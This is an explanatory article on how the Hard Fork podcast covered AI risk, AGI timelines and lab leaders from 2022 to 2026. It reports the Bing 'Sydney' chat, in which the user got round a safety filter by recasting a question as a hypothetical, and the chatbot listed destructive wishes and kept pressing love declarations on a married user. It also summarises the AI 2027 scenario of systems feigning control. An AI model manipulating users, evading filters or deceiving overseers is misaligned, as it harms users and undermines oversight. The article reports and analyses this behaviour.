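# How the Hard Fork podcast covered AI risk and AGI, 2022 to 2026

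## The show, its hosts and the Sydney episodes

*Hard Fork* was a weekly technology podcast from The New York Times. Kevin Roose, then a technology columnist at the paper, and Casey Newton, founder of the newsletter *Platformer*, hosted it from October 2022 to September 2026. Artificial intelligence was at first one of several subjects and became the main one. The hosts interviewed the people who run the leading AI companies, asked them how they meant to keep their products safe, and argued with each other about the answers. Their coverage of AI's dangers first reached a wide audience in February 2023, with three episodes about a Microsoft chatbot that called itself Sydney.

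Roose had become known for *The Unlikely Disciple*, a book about his time undercover at Liberty University, an evangelical college. He joined the Times as a columnist in 2017 and later wrote *Futureproof*, a book on living with automation. Newton spent many years at the technology site *The Verge*. His fiancé works at Anthropic, one of the AI companies whose executives came on the show, and Newton discloses the relationship in his columns on AI.

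Newton (2026) recalled in *What was Hard Fork?* that he and Roose pitched the show in 2021, at the height of the enthusiasm for cryptocurrency, and expected to cover the attempt to rebuild the internet on blockchains. A hard fork is a change of rules that splits a blockchain in two. That year Roose sold one of his columns as a digital token for $560,000, which went to charity. Crypto was in decline by the time the first episode came out, and an early episode covered the collapse of the exchange FTX. OpenAI released ChatGPT a few weeks into the run, and the hosts soon began to take large language models very seriously. These are programs that learn from enormous amounts of text to predict which words come next.

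New episodes came out on Fridays and ran about an hour, usually covering two or three topics with a guest or two. The loose format suited a subject that kept changing. Roose told the podcast Longform, "We can change our minds," comparing the show with the permanence of print. The hosts could admit on air that they did not know what to make of something and return to it a month later.

In June 2026 the two hosts announced that they were leaving *Hard Fork*, and their last episode came out on September 18. On September 16, NPR (2026) announced their next show, *Machine Gods*, which would start in October, run twice a week and air on public radio from early 2027. Roose said in the announcement that most coverage of AI "is either cheerleading or doomsaying." That complaint helped motivate what the two would soon call AI realism.

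### Four terms

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means an AI system that can match or exceed people at nearly any cognitive task, though guests on the show set different thresholds for it. An existential risk is a risk that humanity dies out or permanently loses control of its future. A person's p(doom) is their estimate of the probability that AI causes human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. There is no agreed way to calculate it, and two people who give the same number may have different disasters in mind. Alignment is the work of making an AI system pursue the aims its makers intend.

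### "Bing's Revenge"

On February 7, 2023, Microsoft presented a new version of its search engine Bing with a built-in chatbot. The underlying model came from OpenAI. Mollman (2023) noted in *Fortune* that Microsoft had invested billions in the company. Three days later, the hosts had OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, on the show. Altman returned to the show that November.

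The Times presented that episode, *Bing's Revenge + Google's AI Faceplant* (2023), as a story about competition, in which Microsoft had opened "a new era in search" and a botched preview of Google's rival chatbot, Bard, had lowered Google's stock price by 7 percent. The Next Big Idea Club later quoted Roose as saying after the demonstration, "I'm switching my desktop computer's default search engine to Bing."

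### The conversation of February 14

On the evening of Valentine's Day, after his wife had gone to bed, Roose tested the chatbot's limits. The following week, he told Derek Thompson, host of the podcast *Plain English*, that he had seen screenshots from other testers doing the same. The two-hour chat ran to some 10,000 words. The Times printed all of it beside Roose's column about the experience, *A Conversation With Bing’s Chatbot Left Me Deeply Unsettled* (Roose, 2023), so readers could compare the two.

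Roose began by asking about the chatbot's code name and operating instructions, both of which had already leaked. The replies were cheerful and evasive. When he asked which of its rules it would change, the answer was none. He then asked what new ability it would like (seeing images) and what caused it stress (inappropriate requests). Next he brought up the psychologist Carl Jung's idea of a shadow self, the part of the personality that people repress and hide. The first reply was a summary of Jung from the web, then "I'm just a chat mode" and a few maybes.

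Roose pressed the chatbot to describe such a self, if it had one, and to "be as unfiltered as possible." He suggested that this self might wish to see images or to change its rules. The chatbot began its reply with a disclaimer, "This is just an experiment," and then gave a long list of wishes, including "I want to be free" and "I want to be alive." Two other wishes on the list, to see images and to change its rules, came from Roose's question.

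Roose praised the answer and asked what the shadow self would most like to be. The chatbot said it would like to be a human. When he asked what destructive acts it might enjoy, a list appeared and then vanished, replaced by a stock refusal; Microsoft evidently had a separate safety filter running over the output. Roose asked again, framing the question as a pure hypothetical that would break no rules, and this time the list stayed on the screen. It included wiping Bing's data, hacking other websites and manipulating users into dangerous acts. He then asked whether the shadow self wanted something "darker, and even more extreme." According to the Times's note in the transcript, the next answer included a deadly virus and stolen nuclear codes before the filter removed that too. The chatbot then asked to change the subject. Roose urged it, "as a friend, to keep going," and it called him "pushy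 or manipulative."

Roose apologized, and the tone turned friendly again. When he asked for the names of the engineers who had built the system, the chatbot gave Alice, Bob and Carol, the stock placeholder names of computer science, and invented anecdotes about each. Roose remarked that its makers were probably afraid it would "become too powerful and betray them," and the conversation returned to hacking. The chatbot ended one of these messages by asking whether he believed, trusted and liked it. "i trust you and i like you!" he typed. It offered to tell him a secret, and he asked for "something you've never told anyone." After more build-up, it wrote, "I'm Sydney, and I'm in love with you," which the Times later put at the start of the next episode's description.

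Roose wrote in the column that this declaration came "out of nowhere," but in the transcript he had just told Sydney that he trusted and liked it, and had asked it for a secret. A confession of love is a fairly natural continuation for a program trained on human stories.

It is harder to blame Roose for what came next. He asked to change the topic, said he was married, and suggested talking about movies and then programming languages, but the chatbot returned to love each time. One reply read, "You're married, but you don't love your spouse." Another said he had just had a boring Valentine's Day dinner. He finally asked for help buying a rake and got a page of sensible advice, but the chatbot's last message of the night was about love again.

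### "The Bing Who Loved Me"

The column appeared on February 16, about a week after Roose had told readers that Bing had replaced Google as his favorite search engine. He now took that back, writing that the chatbot was "not ready for human contact" and that the conversation had disturbed his sleep. He no longer thought that factual errors were the biggest problem with such systems. He worried instead that they would learn to influence people, sometimes toward harmful acts, and might eventually be able to carry out dangerous acts themselves.

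Roose raised most of his critics' later objections in the column itself. He admitted that he had pushed the chatbot "out of its comfort zone," that few people would spend two hours questioning a search engine about its desires, and that his questions might have led to the unhinged replies. He did not think that Sydney was sentient, and he had rolled his eyes the year before when a Google engineer claimed that another chatbot was.

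Five days after appearing on the podcast, Scott gave Roose an interview about the chat. He called it "part of the learning process" and said he did not know why the chatbot had declared its love. He thought the length of the conversation may have contributed, because the further a user teases a model "down a hallucinatory path," the further it moves from reality.

The hosts discussed the story on February 17 in The New York Times' *The Bing Who Loved Me + Elon Rewrites the Algorithm* (2023). Two days later, the Times' daily news podcast, *The Daily*, reran the whole episode. The New York Times' *Sunday Special* (2023) introduced it as a discussion between Roose and Newton of why Bing seemed more powerful and more unsettling "than they initially believed." By that account, Newton had changed his mind too. In 2026, Newton credited Roose's conversation with having "brought AI safety discussions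 into the mainstream." He was judging his own show's most famous moment, but the rerun on *The Daily* suggests that the story did reach a wide audience.

### "Kevin Killed Sydney"

By the third episode, on February 24, Microsoft had limited use of the chatbot. As of February 17, according to a user's summary reproduced in the AI newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge, people could send 50 messages a day, with five exchanges per conversation and no chats about Bing itself. Roose told Thompson that the cap on conversations was first about 11 responses, then five, and that Microsoft was already relaxing it. He said the company had clearly not foreseen that people would use the chatbot this way. The cap followed from Scott's diagnosis that strange replies build up over a long chat, since a short chat gives them no time to develop.

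The episode also discussed how to describe such a system. According to the summary of The New York Times' *Kevin Killed Sydney + Reddit’s C.E.O. Defends Section 230* (2023), Bing "isn't sentient. But it's more than glorified autocomplete." The second sentence answered an existing objection that Roose had goaded a text predictor into melodrama and then reported it as news. Microsoft had made a milder version of this objection in a post that Daring Fireball's *Bing, the Most Exciting Product in Tech* (2023) quoted, saying that the behavior "requires a lot of prompting" and that most users would never see it. The newsletter Disconnect was ruder, publishing a mock Sydney transcript and complaining that the media had "gone mad" publishing real ones.

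The fullest statement of the objection, *How to Understand Large Language Models through Improv* (McGregor, 2023), appeared a month later on the blog of the AI Incident Database, which collects reports of AI systems going wrong. McGregor compared the chatbot to an improvising actor who must accept whatever a partner proposes and build on it. Before the chat began, Microsoft had given the chatbot hidden instructions to be positive and not to reveal the name Sydney. Roose's messages then introduced a different premise, that the chatbot had a dark hidden self. The safety filter inserted refusals, which McGregor presumed became part of the message history, and these pulled the conversation back for a while. But each new message from Roose made the last refusal a smaller part of that history, and on balance the text became darker. McGregor concluded that Microsoft created Sydney and Roose "made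 it Sydney noir."

This account of the mechanism is persuasive and fits the transcript closely. It also fits the experience of Ben Thompson, who writes the business newsletter Stratechery and talked to Sydney for two hours himself that week. Copying other people's prompts did not work for him, so he had to coax the persona out. Whenever the chatbot ran a web search, it tended to revert to being Bing, apparently because the latest message influenced it most. Thompson called the evening "the most surprising and mind-blowing computer experience of my life," though he, too, denied that Sydney was sentient.

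Roose's prompting may largely explain the long confession, but the chatbot was also hostile to other users. In *Bing*, published the day before Roose's column, Willison (2023) collected alarming replies to them. In one widely shared case, a user had only asked where the new *Avatar* film was showing, and the chatbot insisted that the year was still 2022 and demanded an apology. Fortune (2023) found that months earlier a previous version had told a user in India, "You are irrelevant and doomed." McGregor's account explains why the chatbot kept declaring its love once the chat was full of the theme, but that behavior is still unacceptable in a search engine whose user has asked several times to talk about something else. By Microsoft's own instructions, it was a small failure of alignment.

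Roose and McGregor agreed about what the chatbot was. Roose had written that such models are "simply guessing at which answers might be most appropriate," but he and McGregor differed over how reassuring that was. Parmy Olson's *Worse than wrong, Microsoft’s ‘Sydney’ is too convincing* largely agreed with the hosts. It argued that the chatbot was nowhere near sentient and that the danger was its power to convince people otherwise. Newton was still annoyed about the ridicule in 2026, when he described it as an early example of commentators straining to "deny that anything important was happening with LLMs." That criticism fits the mock transcript better than it fits McGregor, who had thought the conversation important enough to annotate at length.

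## Interviews with lab leaders and the p(doom) question

In May 2023, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind signed a one-sentence statement that placed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. All three were building the technology they were warning about, so the obvious question for lab leaders who came on *Hard Fork* was why they continued.

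### Altman, two days before the firing

Roose and Newton interviewed Altman on November 15, 2023. They discussed AGI, alignment, regulation and the quarrel between people who wanted to slow AI down and those who wanted to speed it up. Two days later OpenAI's board fired him, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it.

The hosts released the interview the following Monday, together with an account of the weekend. The firing gave listeners a reason to search the interview for clues about whether the board had thought Altman was moving too fast. Emmett Shear, whom the board had just appointed interim chief executive, said it had not fired Altman over any specific disagreement on safety. Altman got his job back within a week.

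The board's complaint about candor matters more for judging the interview than the quarrel over speed, because an interviewer can ask how a company will decide that a model is safe but has to take much of the answer on trust. OpenAI's directors had far better access than two journalists, and they had just announced that they no longer had confidence in Altman. In Bloomberg's *Inside the Mind of Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026), Amodei, who worked at OpenAI before starting Anthropic, cited distrust and dishonesty among his reasons for leaving. He is not a neutral witness, since he runs a direct competitor.

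### Amodei and the case for building it

Amodei had first come on the show on July 21, 2023. The Times called the episode *Dario Amodei, C.E.O. of Anthropic, on the Paradoxes of A.I. Safety* (2023) and introduced him as someone who had been anxious about AI "since before it was cool." Roose had just spent several weeks at Anthropic's San Francisco headquarters for an article. The episode covered Amodei's anxiety and why building AI safely is so difficult.

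Amodei returned to Hard Fork on February 28, 2025, for *Anthropic’s C.E.O. Dario Amodei on Surviving the A.I. Endgame*. The hosts asked him about Anthropic's newly released Claude 3.7 Sonnet model, the arms race with China, and his hopes and fears for the next two years. One podcast app used a remark of his as the episode's headline: "I'm just worried that it'll be a shock to people when it happens."

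Amodei was also still annoyed about the AI Action Summit, which the French government had hosted in Paris earlier that month. The first summit in the series, held in Britain in 2023, had focused on safety, while the Paris summit gave far more attention to investment. In a passage Reece (2025) transcribed on his blog, Amodei warned officials and company leaders that people would look back on what they had said there. "I don't want to look like a fool," he said, and he thought some attendees would.

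Anthropic had been more polite in its official statement on the summit. The company was "pleased to attend" and appreciated the French government's efforts, but wanted "greater focus and urgency" on AI's risks, on keeping democracies in the lead and on the coming economic upheaval. The substance was similar, but Amodei talked about fools only on the podcast. This is a fair argument for long, informal interviews, which can show how strongly an executive holds a view that the press office has toned down.

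Anthropic's usual explanation for building the technology Amodei worries about is that powerful AI is coming whether or not the company takes part. It argues that it is therefore better to have a careful company among the leaders, where it can study the strongest models and push competitors toward higher standards. Amodei offered some evidence of care in March 2025, when he discussed the delayed release of the first Claude at the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*. Anthropic had a working version in 2022, before ChatGPT came out, and held it back for fear of setting off a race.

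The delay probably lost Anthropic a commercial lead, which makes it better evidence than a statement of principle. But the race started anyway, and Anthropic joined it. Another problem with the argument is that every competitor can use it. If China will build powerful AI regardless, an American company has a reason to hurry, and a Chinese company can reason the same way about the Americans. The argument justifies Anthropic in particular only if the company's presence increases its competitors' caution more than their speed, an empirical claim that is hard to test from outside.

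In a January 2026 essay on the dangers of AI, Amodei called the technology "such a glittering prize" that civilization would find it very difficult to restrain at all, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). He said trillions of dollars a year were at stake. He meant the essay to "jolt people awake," but admitted that the attempt might be futile.

The main objection to Anthropic is that it is competing for the same prize, and Newton raised it sharply on the show. "We're all trying to find the guy who built the Torment Nexus," he said of the essay. The Torment Nexus is an internet joke about a company that proudly builds the horror a science-fiction novel had warned against. The rest of the line comes from a comedy sketch in which a man in a hot-dog costume, standing near a crashed hot-dog-shaped car, joins the search for the driver.

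### What a p(doom) figure can tell a listener

By late 2024, "What's your p(doom)?" was familiar enough in AI circles for the hosts to joke about it. That December, Hard Fork reported from an AI conference where "the subject on everyone's mind was existential doom," in an episode titled "What's Your P(Dyson Sphere)?" A Dyson sphere is a hypothetical structure built around a star to capture its energy, and the joke replaces the chance of doom with the chance that AI brings almost unlimited abundance.

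Asking for a guest's p(doom) makes it harder for them to retreat into saying that AI has both benefits and risks. It also roughly sorts people by how likely they think catastrophe is. In the Bloomberg interview of June 2026, Amodei put the chance of civilizational collapse at 10 to 25 percent. That separates him both from people who think the subject is science fiction and from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a later guest on Hard Fork, who thinks building superhuman AI with anything like current methods would almost certainly cause extinction.

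P(doom) figures are also hard to compare because people define doom differently. Amodei's range refers to the collapse of civilization, which many people might survive. Someone who shared his view of the future but counted only extinction could give a much lower figure, while including a permanent dictatorship run with AI, even one in which nobody died, might raise it.

The time limit matters just as much, because a guest who gives only the total risk has not said how high they think the risk is each year. If the yearly risk is constant, a total of 25 percent works out to about 2.8 percent a year over ten years, or about 0.6 percent a year over fifty. The higher rate would call for emergency measures now, while the lower one would leave time to learn from smaller accidents.

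There is also no track record to test the figure against. Weather forecasters can check whether it rained on about a quarter of the days when they gave a 25 percent chance of rain. Nobody can do this for the end of civilization, so a p(doom) summarizes someone's judgment and is only as good as the reasons behind it. A wide range like Amodei's at least doesn't suggest more precision than such a judgment can have.

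A good follow-up to "What's your p(doom)?" would ask a lab leader what the risk would be without their company, because a single figure doesn't show whether the company should exist. Suppose Amodei put the risk at 20 percent. He would have a case for carrying on if he thought it would be 25 percent without Anthropic, but he should close the company if he thought it would be 15 percent. The interviewer could then ask what evidence would persuade the guest that the company was making things worse.

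### Were the hosts too close to the labs?

The hosts told listeners about two conflicts of interest relevant to these interviews. Newton's fiancé works at Anthropic, and in December 2023, a month after the Altman interview, the Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft, accusing them of using its articles to train AI models without permission.

Any bias from these two conflicts of interest would favor Anthropic over OpenAI, because the show has a tie to Anthropic and the Times is suing OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival, along with Microsoft. A listener who suspected bias should therefore compare how the show treated Anthropic and OpenAI. Toughness toward OpenAI or Microsoft, including Roose's column on Sydney, does little to answer that suspicion.

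There is some evidence that Hard Fork favored Anthropic. In its notes to the 2023 episode, The New York Times described Anthropic as "a safety-focused A.I. start-up" and Claude as its "safety-focused chatbot." Anthropic likes to describe itself this way, and the interview ought to have been testing whether it deserves the description. People from the company also kept returning to the show. *Will ChatGPT Ads Change OpenAI? + Amanda Askell Explains Claude's New Constitution* (2026), released in January, featured the Anthropic philosopher who works on Claude's character, explaining the document that sets out how the model should behave. The other half of the episode was about OpenAI putting advertisements in ChatGPT. Both were reasonable news stories, but pairing them flattered Anthropic.

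Interviews like these can also help a guest by letting him voice his worries. After hearing the 2025 episode, Reece wrote that Amodei "always seems the most level-headed of all the AI company CEOs." A company that markets itself as cautious benefits from that impression, whether or not it is cautious.

The format also made tough questioning harder. The 2023 interview was part of a 72-minute episode that also covered *Deep Fake Love*, a Netflix reality show, and the 2025 interview was part of a 67-minute episode that included HatGPT, a segment in which the hosts pull news stories out of a hat. That left time for a wide-ranging conversation, but little for following up repeatedly on an evasive answer.

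However, Newton's Torment Nexus joke about the head of his fiancé's employer suggests that the relationship did not stop him from voicing the most damaging criticism of the company. He made the joke in the guest's absence, though, which is easier than questioning him in person.

Leaders of the companies being sued still appeared at the podcast's live events, Altman in June 2025 and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, in 2026. Altman raised the lawsuit almost as soon as he was on stage. He attacked the Times for demanding that OpenAI preserve users' chat logs and pressed the hosts for their opinions of the suit. They declined, saying they were not involved in the case.

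## Episodes on AGI timelines and human extinction

The Dyson sphere joke came from The Curve, a conference in Berkeley for people who work on AI or worry about it. Newton told listeners that its most memorable session was "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies," run by Eliezer Yudkowsky. Yudkowsky has warned for a couple of decades about superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, and Newton introduced him as "sort of the original doomer." The hosts spent about an hour in the room while the audience fired questions at him.

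Newton did not endorse the session's title, and he placed Yudkowsky at one extreme of the debate. But he took Yudkowsky and his circle seriously because more than a decade earlier they had looked at progress in neural networks and predicted incredibly powerful models, which "just turned out to be true." He said they might still hit a limit they had not foreseen, but their model of the world had held up so far.

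That is a good reason to hear them out but a weaker reason to believe the title, because the predictions Newton had in mind were mostly about what models would be able to do. Whether a very capable system would kill everyone also depends on its goals, and people who predicted capabilities well won't necessarily predict goals well.

### Yudkowsky's case

Yudkowsky made his case himself on September 12, 2025, in Hard Fork's *Are We Past Peak iPhone? + Eliezer Yudkowsky on A.I. Doom* (2025), shortly before publishing a book with the same title as the Berkeley session. The interview followed a segment on Apple's new phones and lasted about 45 minutes.

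Developers train an AI system rather than writing its goals line by line, and Yudkowsky thinks nobody knows how to give a system far smarter than its makers the goals they intend. He had said on another podcast, *Conversations with Coleman*, in a discussion with the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus and the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, that at the present rate people will end up with something smarter than humanity "whose preferences we could not shape." He said it would by default be indifferent to whether people live, and concluded that they would probably die.

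On *Hard Fork*, Yudkowsky said that a superintelligence might wipe people out intentionally or as a side effect of pursuing its own goals. As evidence, he pointed to chatbots that had already encouraged users in harmful behavior, which their makers had neither wanted nor managed to prevent. He expected this gap between capability and control to become far more dangerous in stronger systems. He proposes an international treaty that would impose a worldwide moratorium on making AI more capable.

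The chatbot cases support Yudkowsky's premise that developers cannot fully shape what a model does, but they don't show that models end up indifferent to people. A chatbot that eggs on a troubled user may have learned a distorted version of helpfulness, and the same chatbot behaves acceptably in most other conversations. Yudkowsky's argument also requires that even a partial failure become fatal once a system is too powerful for anyone to correct. Marcus accepted the premise in the discussion with Aaronson, agreeing that nobody knows how to make these machines do what people want. He worried about "mayhem" but did not think extinction particularly likely.

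Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts a podcast of long technical interviews with AI researchers, considered even a risk far below Yudkowsky's estimate intolerable. On the Hard Fork episode *The Tech Behind Signalgate + Dwarkesh Patel's "Scaling Era"* (March 2025), he called a p(doom) of 10 or 20 percent "unacceptable" and said no country should start a war that had a 20 percent chance of leaving no humans alive. Yet he also thought AI would more likely than not benefit humanity. He asked the hosts how much money would persuade them to live in the year 1500, guessed that no sum would, and hoped people in the future would feel the same way about living in the present. The two views are compatible as forecasts but support different decisions, since a gamble can be likely to succeed and still be too dangerous for anyone to take.

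The last part of the Yudkowsky interview was about whether anyone could stop the technology. The Trump administration wanted faster AI development, and Nvidia was lobbying against limits on selling chips to China. Yudkowsky answered that leaders had avoided nuclear war because they did not want to die or lose their families, and that the same motive could work here. The comparison is a little too favorable to his case, because every leader since 1945 has known what a nuclear weapon does to a city, but a leader would have to accept Yudkowsky's argument before fearing AI in the same way. The discussion also covered shocks that could shift opinion, as ChatGPT had already done and an AI disaster might do again.

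Yudkowsky wanted a broad coalition to prevent extinction, but he was wary of people whose main concern was something else, such as jobs, because that goal might get lost. He firmly opposed violence against AI researchers, arguing that it would not stop a worldwide effort to build AI and would make a treaty harder to get.

Yudkowsky also responded to the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, who has dismissed such fears as unscientific and the product of an "apocalypse cult." He said that critics like Andreessen never offer a technical plan for controlling a superintelligence, and that they avoid the technical argument because they would lose it. This is a strong reply to anyone who expects superintelligence and promises that it will be safe, but a much weaker one to someone who thinks it is many decades away and sees no need for a plan yet. The case for acting now therefore depends heavily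 on timelines.

### AI 2027

Daniel Kokotajlo gave the show's most detailed timeline in April 2025, in the episode *Big Tech's Tariff Chaos + A.I. 2027 + Llama Drama*. Kokotajlo had left OpenAI the year before and accused it of recklessness. His nonprofit, the AI Futures Project, had just published *AI 2027*, a month-by-month story about how the next few years might go. The hosts gave him credit for a similar exercise in 2021, which had got a lot right. One of them told listeners that the new report was science fiction, though grounded in checkable predictions.

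The story describes a feedback loop in AI research. A company builds AI systems that can do the work of its best software engineers. The systems still lack the judgment to pick promising experiments, known as research taste, and they work badly together in large groups. But they turn instructions into working code very quickly, so the company's human researchers need only about six months to train them in the missing skills. The resulting AI researchers improve the algorithms about 25 times faster than before, with no additional computing power. They go through several new paradigms in the second half of 2027 and are vastly superior to humans by the end of the year.

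After that the story has two endings. In the one the group thought most likely, the companies race on, the systems only pretend to be under control, and humanity may die out. Kokotajlo found this depressing, so the group wrote a second ending in which a company slows down and solves alignment in a couple of months. But a committee of chief executives and the president then commands an army of superintelligences, and Kokotajlo told the hosts he wanted something more democratic.

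Roose had collected reactions to the report while writing a column about it, and the hosts put several to Kokotajlo. One prominent researcher had thought it was an April Fools' joke. Kokotajlo said, "Go write your own damn scenario then." He argued that any honest story containing superintelligence would sound outlandish, and that a story could sound normal only by assuming that progress stalls, which he thought was possible but not the most likely outcome.

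The MIT economist David Autor had sent Roose a better objection. He wrote that language models are a superpowered version of one part of human thought, and that strengthening that part does not supply the others: "I just don't believe that swimming faster and faster allows you to fly." Kokotajlo agreed. He said the automated coders would not be AGI, and that researchers would need several more breakthroughs, which the coders would help them reach sooner.

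This is a large concession, because the schedule then depends on how much sooner. Kokotajlo said the later stages could go five times slower than in the story, taking about five years, or five times faster, taking about two months. If the automated coders arrived on the last day of 2027, superintelligence could follow at any time from early 2028 to the end of 2032. Governments could have anywhere from almost no time to a full presidential term to react.

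Saffron Huang, a researcher at Anthropic, worried that vivid stories of this kind might help bring about what they describe. Kokotajlo said he had worried about that since the project began. He recalled that Altman had once publicly credited Yudkowsky with speeding up AGI by drawing attention to it. Kokotajlo was betting that openness would do more good than harm, because he did not trust private negotiations among a few insiders.

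### How the dated predictions have held up

Kokotajlo made his most easily checked prediction in passing. He described how the evaluation group METR gives an AI system some computing power and eight hours to make progress on a research problem, then compares it with human researchers under the same conditions. "In a year or two," he said, AI systems would "autonomously do eight hour long ML research tasks," which set a deadline of April 2027. By December 2026, the strongest public models often finished software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and AI did a growing share of the leading labs' research. He named no success rate, but on any ordinary reading his prediction came true months before the deadline.

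His main forecast, about fully autonomous AI that could do the job of top engineers, is still open. He said, "I'm only like 50% confident that it will happen by the end of 2027." In December 2026, AI wrote most of the code at the leading labs, but finishing a day's task is still less than doing a top engineer's whole job without supervision. The forecast has another year to run, and neither outcome can prove a single 50 percent forecast wrong. The published story is a stricter test because it has these coders at work by early 2027.

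The title *AI 2027* gives a misleading idea of what its writers believed. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), co-author Eli Lifland said the story's timeline roughly matched Kokotajlo's median when they began writing, but that median had moved later by the time they published. The team still considered 2027 one of the most likely single years for the takeoff, which is consistent with thinking it more likely to happen in some later year.

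Patel was more cautious. He said "I don't think that's particularly likely" of the idea that AGI or something beyond it would arrive within two years, and suggested that it might take five or ten. He called it "cope," or comforting self-deception, to say it would never happen. He didn't give a formal test, but he described AGI's economic value in terms of a fully autonomous remote worker. The Remote Labor Index comes close to measuring this by giving AI agents real freelance projects and counting how often the result is at least as good as a professional's. Mazeika and colleagues reported a best score of 2.5 percent when they introduced it in October 2025. In November 2026 Anthropic reported 41.3 percent for Claude Fable 5.2. That is still well short of a worker who can take any remote job, and with under four months of the two years left, Patel's doubt looks sound. His remark that models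 were not good at doing things "in the real world or even the digital world" is now out of date, at least for the digital world.

Other statements are too vague to score. Before Kokotajlo came on, one of the hosts proposed putting the conversation in a time capsule until 2027 and bet that "a good number of things in that scenario actually did come true." Depending on how strictly "a good number" is read, he could already have won the bet or could never win it. The other host hoped they would still be doing a podcast in two years, and they are, though under a different name.

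In his February 2025 interview, Amodei looked two years ahead, but his remark about a coming "shock" didn't include a date or a cause. Lifland told AXRP that vague statements are more likely to be true, but that a detailed scenario can be useful even if it is unlikely.

### "Do we hype up A.I. too much?"

Max Read, who writes the newsletter *Read Max*, thought journalists should stop talking about AGI. "I don't think it means anything," he said of the term in the *Columbia Journalism Review*'s *Q&A* (April 2025), an interview published soon after Roose had argued in a column that most people were underestimating AI. Read argued that nobody could measure whether AGI had arrived, and that the word encouraged readers to imagine Dr. Frankenstein throwing a switch when the real changes were gradual and already under way.

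He also asked who gained from talk of imminent AGI. It helped the companies raise money, and OpenAI's contract with Microsoft at the time allowed OpenAI to end the partnership once its board declared that AGI had been achieved. Read conceded that people in the industry did talk this way, but thought reporters should keep their distance from the industry's vocabulary. "You become part of the industry when you do that," he said of announcing that AGI is coming.

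Patel had partly supported this suspicion on Hard Fork two weeks earlier. One of the hosts asked how seriously the big companies took AGI, since they seemed, from their products, mainly worried about chatbots replacing search. Patel answered that almost none of their leaders really believed in it. A company that did, he said, would care less about its chatbot market share and much more about building autonomous workers and securing the computing power to run them.

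Later progress has weakened one of Read's points. He wanted someone to explain why AI would succeed where crypto had failed, and AI agents that complete two-fifths of a set of paid freelance projects are a large part of the answer. His complaint about the term "AGI" has held up well. In October 2026 the Free Press Journal reported that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind expected AGI within two to three years, meaning a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities. A month later, according to Digg, his co-founder Shane Legg gave a provisional 65 percent chance of "Minimal AGI" before 2028. Two founders of the same company were using the term for different things, which a listener could not have known from the dates alone.

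In July 2025, a Hard Fork episode examined whether the show hyped AI too much and downplayed the harms, and played short critiques from five people. They included Read, Berkeley professor Alison Gopnik, and Brian Merchant, who wrote the book *Blood in the Machine* and writes the newsletter of the same name. In the newsletter post *On AGI, mass automation, and what the Luddites really fought against*, Merchant recalled that he had already urged the hosts to have more AI critics on the show. Roose had joked that he would agree if he could brand Merchant with the words "FEEL THE AGI." Merchant accepted, provided he could brand Roose with "THE LUDDITES WERE RIGHT."

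The joke touches on a real disagreement. As Read described Merchant's work to CJR, it treats opposition to AI as a dispute over livelihoods, so people can have good reason to oppose AI even when it works. Merchant's objection therefore gets stronger as models improve. The show sometimes discussed AI's effect on workers. In the Patel episode, one host worried that employers would raise their expectations until workers had no time to think. But the same episode included a joke that AI might automate everyone else in the office while the podcasters kept their jobs.

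In *Why I stopped listening to Hard Fork*, Max Long, a regular listener since late 2023, wrote that the hosts used the July segment to defend their approach as rational and right. He thought they had dismissed the criticism, and found it telling that they had confined it to a single segment. In October of that year, he wrote that most of the points had not come up again. He also accused the show of an "unflinching confidence" that AGI was imminent and would be good for humanity.

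The second half of that accusation is hard to reconcile with the 45-minute interview the show had given Yudkowsky a month earlier. But the interview is little evidence against the first half, because Yudkowsky and the company leaders both expect superintelligence, even though they disagree about whether it would be a catastrophe. An episode about extinction can leave a listener more convinced that AGI is near.

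In its defense, the show also interviewed people who doubted the timeline. In the spring of 2025, Arvind Narayanan of Princeton appeared on the episode *Meta on Trial + Is A.I. a ‘Normal’ Technology? + HatGPT*. In June 2026, the hosts put his collaborator Sayash Kapoor on stage with Kokotajlo. Kapoor expected AI to spread through society as earlier technologies had, while Kokotajlo, according to the episode notes, still thought an unprecedented acceleration was "just around the corner."

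## How Roose's and Newton's views differ and have changed

Both hosts came to fear AI more than they had when *Hard Fork* began, and most of this change happened early. Roose's views shifted over about a week in February 2023, and Newton's over about four months, from the release of ChatGPT to March 2023. Their later warnings were broader and more urgent but mostly built on what they already believed.

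### Roose, from Bing to *The AGI Chronicles*

That week, Roose went from making Bing his default search engine to calling its chatbot unfit for human contact. This was mainly a judgment on one product, which Microsoft could restrict. By July 2023 he was writing about people who feared much larger dangers from AI. His profile of Anthropic called the company "the white-hot center of AI doomerism," a phrase Newton (2026) was still quoting in *The AI safety vibe shift*. The phrase described Anthropic's staff and does not show that Roose shared their fear.

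In March 2025, Roose gave his own view in his Times column, writing that what was happening in AI was "bigger than most people understand." Camille Bromley of CJR grouped the column with several others from that spring. The Times columnist Ezra Klein had just reported that his sources expected AGI within two or three years, and Joshua Rothman of The New Yorker urged people outside the industry to join the discussion. Bromley thought these writers were mainly addressing other progressive journalists and policymakers.

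Roose introduced the claim with "I've come to believe," but the change was closer to a shift in emphasis than a change of mind. In 2023 he already worried that such systems would learn to manipulate people and might one day carry out dangerous acts. Two years later he mainly criticized the public's lack of attention.

Max Read, the newsletter writer who wanted journalists to drop the term AGI, told Bromley that he did not think journalists had underestimated AI at all. He said the most prominent technology columnists at the biggest papers were "unquestionably non-skeptics" and the Times had been a huge driver of the latest hype. He suspected that Roose got his picture of the opposition from replies on social media, where people tell him that AI is a Ponzi scheme. Read was probably right about the columnists, but Roose had written about most people, and his claim held up better there. In September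 2026 Newton still wrote that the mainstream had "largely written off existential risk as a fantasy," though he is hardly an independent witness on this point. Read could accept a case for AI as the biggest current story if it meant that AI was comparable to the printing press, not that it was a new kind of mind.

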